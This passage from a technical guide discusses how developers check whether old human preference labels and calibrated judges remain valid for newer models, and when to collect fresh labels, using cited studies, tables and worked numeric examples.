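Sensitivity is the share of true wins that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of true losses that it recognises. This estimate was off by less than 0.007 on average across all the shifts. However, it is noisy, and its error was more than three times the calibrated judge's when the two sets matched.

A judge that overrates half the responses by 0.1 and underrates the other half by 0.1 has an average error of zero. To keep overrating at some scores from cancelling underrating at others, *expected calibration error* sorts responses into bins by score and averages the absolute gap between each bin's mean score and mean rating. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tracked this measure in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* while training a policy on math problems with reinforcement learning. They calibrated a judge on 1,024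 responses from other models and then left it unchanged. Over 25,600 of the policy's responses during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a conventional judge built on the same model. They saw no sign that the gap between score and truth grew during training.

When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The judge hadn't changed, but the problems were harder. A low calibration error is also not enough on its own, because a judge that gives every response a score equal to the overall rate of correct answers has zero error but can't rank the responses.

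**Scores outside the labelled range.** If the new model's responses score above or below every labelled response, the calibration has no data for those scores. Landesberg and Narayan accept up to 5% of responses falling outside the range. In their programming test, 31% of the answers from a deliberately faulty policy scored below the old model's 10th percentile, and the audit showed that the judge had overrated that policy by 0.28.

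### The reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs

For training, the developer needs to know whether the reward model still orders responses correctly. The measure is the share of fresh preference pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. If it is right on 70% of 200 pairs, the standard error is

√(0.7 · 0.3 / 200) = 0.032

and the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%, or roughly 6 points either side. Narrowing it to 3 points takes about 900 pairs. With 200, even a true drop of 5 points from a known earlier accuracy would usually go unnoticed.

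Accuracy can drop even when the reward model has not become worse. If the new model's answers are all fairly good, people disagree about them more often, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict their labels. The developer can estimate this limit by having two people judge some of the same pairs. Good accuracy on random pairs also doesn't rule out overoptimisation, because a random sample may contain hardly any of the responses that the reward model overrates most. Adding pairs with unusually high scores and reporting the results for them separately helps to detect it.

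### Where the limits come from

| Measurement | Suggested limit | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS share | at least 30% | Landesberg and Narayan | Variance at most 3.3 times as large |
| ESS share | about 10% | implied by Rhee | None given |
| Largest weight's share | below 1%, averaged over repeated samples | Chatterjee and Diaconis | An example value |
| Pareto shape k | at most 0.7 | Vehtari and colleagues | Theory and simulations |
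| TTC | at least 70% | Landesberg and Narayan | No calculation shown |
| Affinity of judge scores | at least 0.85 | Landesberg and Narayan | A conventional level of overlap |
| Scores outside the labelled range | at most 5% | Landesberg and Narayan | Bias of at most 5 points from these responses |

KL divergence and classifier accuracy have no accepted limit. The limit for k has the best support, but that support comes from general statistical problems, not from language models. None of these works checked whether its limits separate reliable from unreliable uses of human preference data. The limits are conventions, so a developer should treat a value just inside one much like a value just outside it.

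### Checking one dataset

Suppose a developer has 2,000 yes-or-no ratings of model 1's responses, with an average approval of 0.70, and a judge calibrated on those ratings. The judge gives model 2's responses an average of 0.78. The checks below start with the one that needs the fewest resources. All the numbers are invented.

1. **Look for other changes.** The rating instructions are the same as before. A classifier trained on old and new prompts is right 51% of the time, so users seem to be asking much the same things.
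2. **Compare model 1 with itself.** The developer computes the probabilities of the old responses again and divides them by the recorded ones. The ESS share is 97%, so the probabilities are accurate enough to use. At 26%, as for the clone, the developer would have to fix them or skip the next step.
3. **Examine the raw weights for model 2.** They average 0.88 with a standard error of 0.10, which is acceptable. But the ESS is only 80, or 4% of the sample, the largest weight has a 6% share, and k is 0.74. With an ESS of 80, the interval for the approval rate would be about 10 points either side, too wide to confirm a gain of 8 points.
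4. **Compare the responses.** The KL divergence is 2 nats, the classifier is right 80% of the time, and TTC is 55%. About 10% of model 2's responses have larger weights than any labelled response. The developer gives up on the weights and turns to the judge.
5. **Check the range of the judge's scores.** Only 3% of model 2's responses score outside the labelled range, so the calibration applies to nearly all of them.
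6. **Collect 200 fresh ratings of model 2.** The judge's average error is −0.09, with an interval from −0.15 to −0.03, so the judge overrates model 2.
7. **Have the same raters judge 200 of the old responses again,** mixed in with the new ones and without saying which is which. The average error on these is −0.01, with an interval of 6 points either side. A large change in the raters' standards is therefore unlikely to be the cause.
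8. **Test the reward model if the labels will also be used for training.** It orders 70% of 200 fresh pairs correctly, compared with 76% of held-out old pairs. The interval for the fresh pairs reaches 76%, so the developer needs more pairs before concluding that the reward model has become less accurate.

After the correction from step 6, model 2's estimated approval rate is 0.69, with an interval of about 6 points on either side. The corrected estimate no longer shows the 8-point gain from the judge's ratings.

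## What fresh labels add, and when to collect them

In the last example, 200 fresh ratings were enough to cancel an apparent gain of 8 points. A developer who is paying raters anyway could replace the old labels instead of correcting them. How much this improves the trained model seems to depend on the task.

### An early comparison

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In some runs they collected labels only on the original model's responses (offline collection), and in others they kept collecting labels during training (online collection). In the online runs they refitted the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels so far. They scheduled three quarters of the training run's labels for its first half.

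Two of the tasks were to continue a story excerpt either cheerfully or with vivid physical detail. With 5,000 labels per model, the online models won 50% and 52% of comparisons with the offline ones, so continuing to collect labels made no real difference. It helped more with summaries, where each model had 60,000 labels. Raters preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table, which gives 65% for news articles.

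Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed little data, since 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. A pretrained model probably already represents whether a text is cheerful, so a reward model built on it can recognise cheerfulness in text unlike its training examples. The style policies also stayed within about 10 nats of the original model. The summarising policy, by contrast, copied the first three words of the source in 28% of Reddit summaries and 78% of news summaries, compared with 1% and 10% for the original model. Labels on the original model's summaries would have provided little information about copied ones.

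The result for summaries is fairly uncertain, though. Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human raters is expensive. On the Reddit posts, the model with 60,000 labels lost to one with 30,000 in 60% of comparisons, so chance differences between runs may be nearly as large as the advantage of online collection. Raters also preferred the copying model to human-written summaries 96% of the time, perhaps because they could easily check accuracy by looking for copied text. Online collection moved quickly, which made such shortcuts harder to catch, and poor raters' labels sometimes entered training before anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches, labeling one model's responses, training the next model, and then labeling that model's responses.

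### Repeated collection at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used this approach for an early assistant. Roughly every week, Anthropic mixed new comparisons with the existing ones and trained new reward models and policies. The reward models were least reliable at high scores, where the first dataset had few examples. The newest policies produced more high-scoring responses. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, raters talked to several versions at once.

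According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta also worked in weekly rounds for Llama 2 and kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the training data throughout.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Four of the team's batches of labels are dated 25 to 41 days apart, and the team trained each new reward model on all the batches so far. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with raters about stored conversations.

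| Newest labels in training | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Reward models were 11 to 16 points less accurate on the next batch of labels than on the newest batch in their training data. Adding the new labels to the training data restored accuracy without lowering it on older batches. On pairs from live chats with raters, the September reward model's accuracy fell from 61% on its own batch to 50% on the next, no better than guessing.

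The table shows that new labels were necessary, but not that the change of model made them so, and it doesn't establish how quickly labels go stale. If the cause was the chatbot moving steadily away from its earlier self, the September reward model should have been less accurate on December's pairs than on October's, but it did no worse. Each batch may have had its own mix of prompts and sources of responses.

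Fresh prompts can help even without fresh labels. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version of a chatbot and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In a test on live users, the recent prompts increased use per active user by 10.6% and the share of users who were active by 1.6%, compared with the older prompts. These prompts include the chatbot's own earlier replies, so they go out of date whenever it changes.

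Nie and colleagues also found a warning sign that could help developers decide when to collect the next batch. Their reward models scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. After version 12 was released, use per active user fell by 2.9%. They now treat a predicted win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the user and internal win rates, as a sign of overoptimisation. That would be a sensible point to stop training and collect new labels from raters.

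### Old and new pairs compared

New batches usually make the dataset larger, which could explain much of their benefit. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only comparisons from their initial models, while the second used equal shares from the initial models, best-of-N sampling and the later policies. Raters clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain did not come from having more data. Bai and colleagues did not train a policy on new comparisons alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the old ones still helped.

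In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared three ways to choose a reward model's training data over four rounds, with a gold reward model in place of raters. They trained on only the newest labels, on a sample from all rounds, or on every label collected so far. Using every label worked best, but by the fourth round it took four times as much data as using only the newest. With equal amounts of data, the sample was only slightly better than the newest labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

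In these runs, every round restarted the policy from the original model. This may be why old labels remained useful, since the policy would again produce the kinds of response they covered as it trained. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with new labels.

New pairs are not always better than old ones for DPO. Sun and colleagues trained three models for two rounds on either UltraFeedback responses ("old") or the model's own responses ("new"). An automatic preference model labelled both kinds, so the comparison isolates the effect of the responses. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

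| Pairs used | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Old | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| New | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Old, then old | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Old, then new | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| New, then old | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| New, then new | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 did better with new pairs throughout. Zephyr did best with old pairs first and then new ones. Phi-2 hardly improved with either, and the differences between its results could be due to chance.

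Sun and colleagues explain this by variety and quality. A weak model's own responses are mostly poor, so comparing them reveals little about what a good answer looks like. To test this explanation, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which were better than the UltraFeedback pairs but less varied. In the first round, the Llama 3 pairs raised Zephyr's win rate to only 13.5%, compared with 20.8% for UltraFeedback. In the second round, after Zephyr had been trained on UltraFeedback, they raised it to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for more UltraFeedback pairs.

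They also propose a test for choosing between old and new pairs. The developer compares the current model's responses with the old ones to the same prompts, and uses new pairs if the model's responses win more than half the time. Llama 3 won 62% of its comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. After a round of training on old pairs, Zephyr won 66%, and new pairs were better for it. The test failed once. After Zephyr had trained on its own responses first, it won 58%, but old pairs still helped it more. With human raters, 200 comparisons would give a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to classify the three original models.

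Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a reason why such a test might work. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref · (π_w / π_l)^(1/β)

With β = 1 and rejected responses from the reference model, this is π_w, so the policy learns to write like the preferred responses. New pairs should then help mainly when their preferred responses are better than the old ones.

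Their experiments on UltraFeedback prompts support this. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained to prefer the best of five responses over the worst. Replacing the rejected response with the second best lowered the score to 33.6%, while replacing the preferred response with the second worst lowered it to 25.8%. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Using 20% on-policy data was no better than using 10%. Both DPO studies used automatic labels, so neither tests whether people's old judgments still hold.

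### Pooling labels from several models

Bai et al. and Nie et al. both kept their old comparisons and added the new ones, which is reasonable if the reward model is flexible enough to fit both. But to estimate the new model's average rating, the developer needs to weight the pooled labels. The balance heuristic, for example, weights each label by the response's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the mixture of models that supplied the labels. For preference pairs in which both responses came from the same model, the developer uses the product of each model's probabilities for the two responses instead.

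In the three-response example, 900 labels on the old model's responses are worth about 450 fresh ones with self-normalised weights. Pooling them with 100 fresh labels on the new model's responses raises this to about 650. Each fresh label adds as much as about two would alone, because it also reduces the largest weights on the old labels.

On long responses, most of the estimate's precision comes from the new labels. In the 200-token case with s² = 8, the 900 old labels alone have an effective sample size of less than 1. Pooling them with 100 new labels raises it to about 140. The old labels add about 40 because the old model also gave roughly a quarter of the new model's responses fairly often. If the two models' responses don't overlap at all, the old labels get weights near zero, and the estimate is just the average of the new labels.

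As before, the weights correct only for the responses, so labels gathered over several years may still reflect outdated standards.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is more informative when its outcome is less certain. The information that a label provides about the gap between two scores is p · (1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. This is 0.25 at even odds and 0.048 at 95%, so one comparison at even odds provides about as much information as five at 95%. But even odds can also mean that people disagree, and choosing only uncertain comparisons can miss responses that the reward model greatly overrates, because it will give them a high chance of winning. It therefore makes sense to spend part of the budget on the responses with the highest scores.

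Ziegler and colleagues list, but didn't test, three criteria from the active learning literature for choosing which pairs of responses to label. A developer can pick the pairs where the reward model is least certain, those that would change it most, or those that a classifier can most easily tell from the pairs already labelled. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) instead draws the two responses in each pair from two different policies, both updated on all the earlier labels.

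Labels chosen this way are not a random sample, so their plain average is a poor measure of the new model. The developer can divide each label's weight by the probability of selecting it, if that probability is known and never zero, or keep a separate random sample for measurement.

How raters work also affects how useful their labels are. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved a reward model by 0.4 points. Giving raters guidelines and notes on what mattered for each task raised the gain to 1.1 points, and letting them use search engines and other AI models raised it to 3.2. It may therefore be better to buy fewer labels that are made more carefully.

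Nie and colleagues found that one label per pair was enough for training but not for testing. When they tested a reward model on single labels, its accuracy was 59% both before and after training. On pairs where three raters agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%, although these pairs are probably easier than average.

### Automatic relabelling

An AI judge is a cheaper source of new labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a human comparison at $2 to $5 and an automatic one at a tenth of that, with 85% to 90% agreement between the two. Lambert's estimates imply an even larger difference in price.

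Fresh labels are useful only if they contain information that the reward model doesn't already have. If a reward model labels new responses using its own probabilities, its existing scores already fit those labels best. Refitting the model to them may change its scores a little, but it can't show which scores people would disagree with.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, observed this problem in image generators that score their own pictures. When the scorer was frozen, its rank correlation with an external panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed. They then trained the generator for five rounds of 2,000 steps, updating the scorer between rounds on new images it had labelled itself. Agreement recovered briefly each time, but its peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

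To fix this, they sent a few images to the panel, choosing those whose scores had risen furthest above a frozen copy's. The panel's scores came from three automatic scorers built to predict human preferences, not from people. With external scores for only one image in 16, the generator did better on two benchmarks than one trained with external scores for every image. They also changed how the generator scored the remaining images, so the external scores don't explain the whole improvement.

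Automatic updates sometimes work. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) updated a reward model in each round with data from the latest image generator. The reward model kept improving, though only marginally after several rounds.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has 1,000 old comparisons between a short and a long answer, and raters preferred the long one in 70% of them. At $3 each, $600 buys 200 new comparisons. The developer can pool these with the old ones or use only the new ones to estimate how often raters now prefer the long answer. The table shows the typical error of each estimate, in percentage points, for different true rates.

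| Raters who now prefer the long answer | Pool old and new | New only |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 65% | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 60% | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 3.5 |

Keeping the old labels is better only if the share has moved by less than about 4 points. To check, the developer could spend $300 to have current raters rejudge 100 of the old pairs, and discard the old labels if 60 or fewer of these favour the long answer. This test would detect a fall to 50% about 98% of the time and a fall to 60% about 54% of the time. If nothing had changed, the developer would discard good labels only 2% of the time. The test would usually miss a fall to 65%, but in that case keeping or discarding the old labels makes a difference of only one point.

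The $300 spent on the audit also buys training data, since the 100 new verdicts are current labels. But they concern the old model's answers, and the remaining money covers only 100 comparisons of the new model's. If the new model writes answers unlike any in the file, judging old pairs again won't help with those, and most of the budget should go to new pairs. The audit is more useful if the answers are similar but the instructions or the raters have changed. If raters favour the long answer in only 55% of new pairs, they may have changed their minds or the new model's long answers may be worse, and new pairs alone can't show which.

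At a tenth of the price, the same $600 would buy 2,000 automatic labels. But if the automatic judge agrees with people 87.5% of the time and errs equally often in both directions, a true share of 70% would be measured as 65%. That 5-point error is larger than the typical error with 200 human labels, and buying more automatic labels doesn't reduce it. To correct it, the developer would first have to spend some of the money on human labels to measure the judge's error rates.
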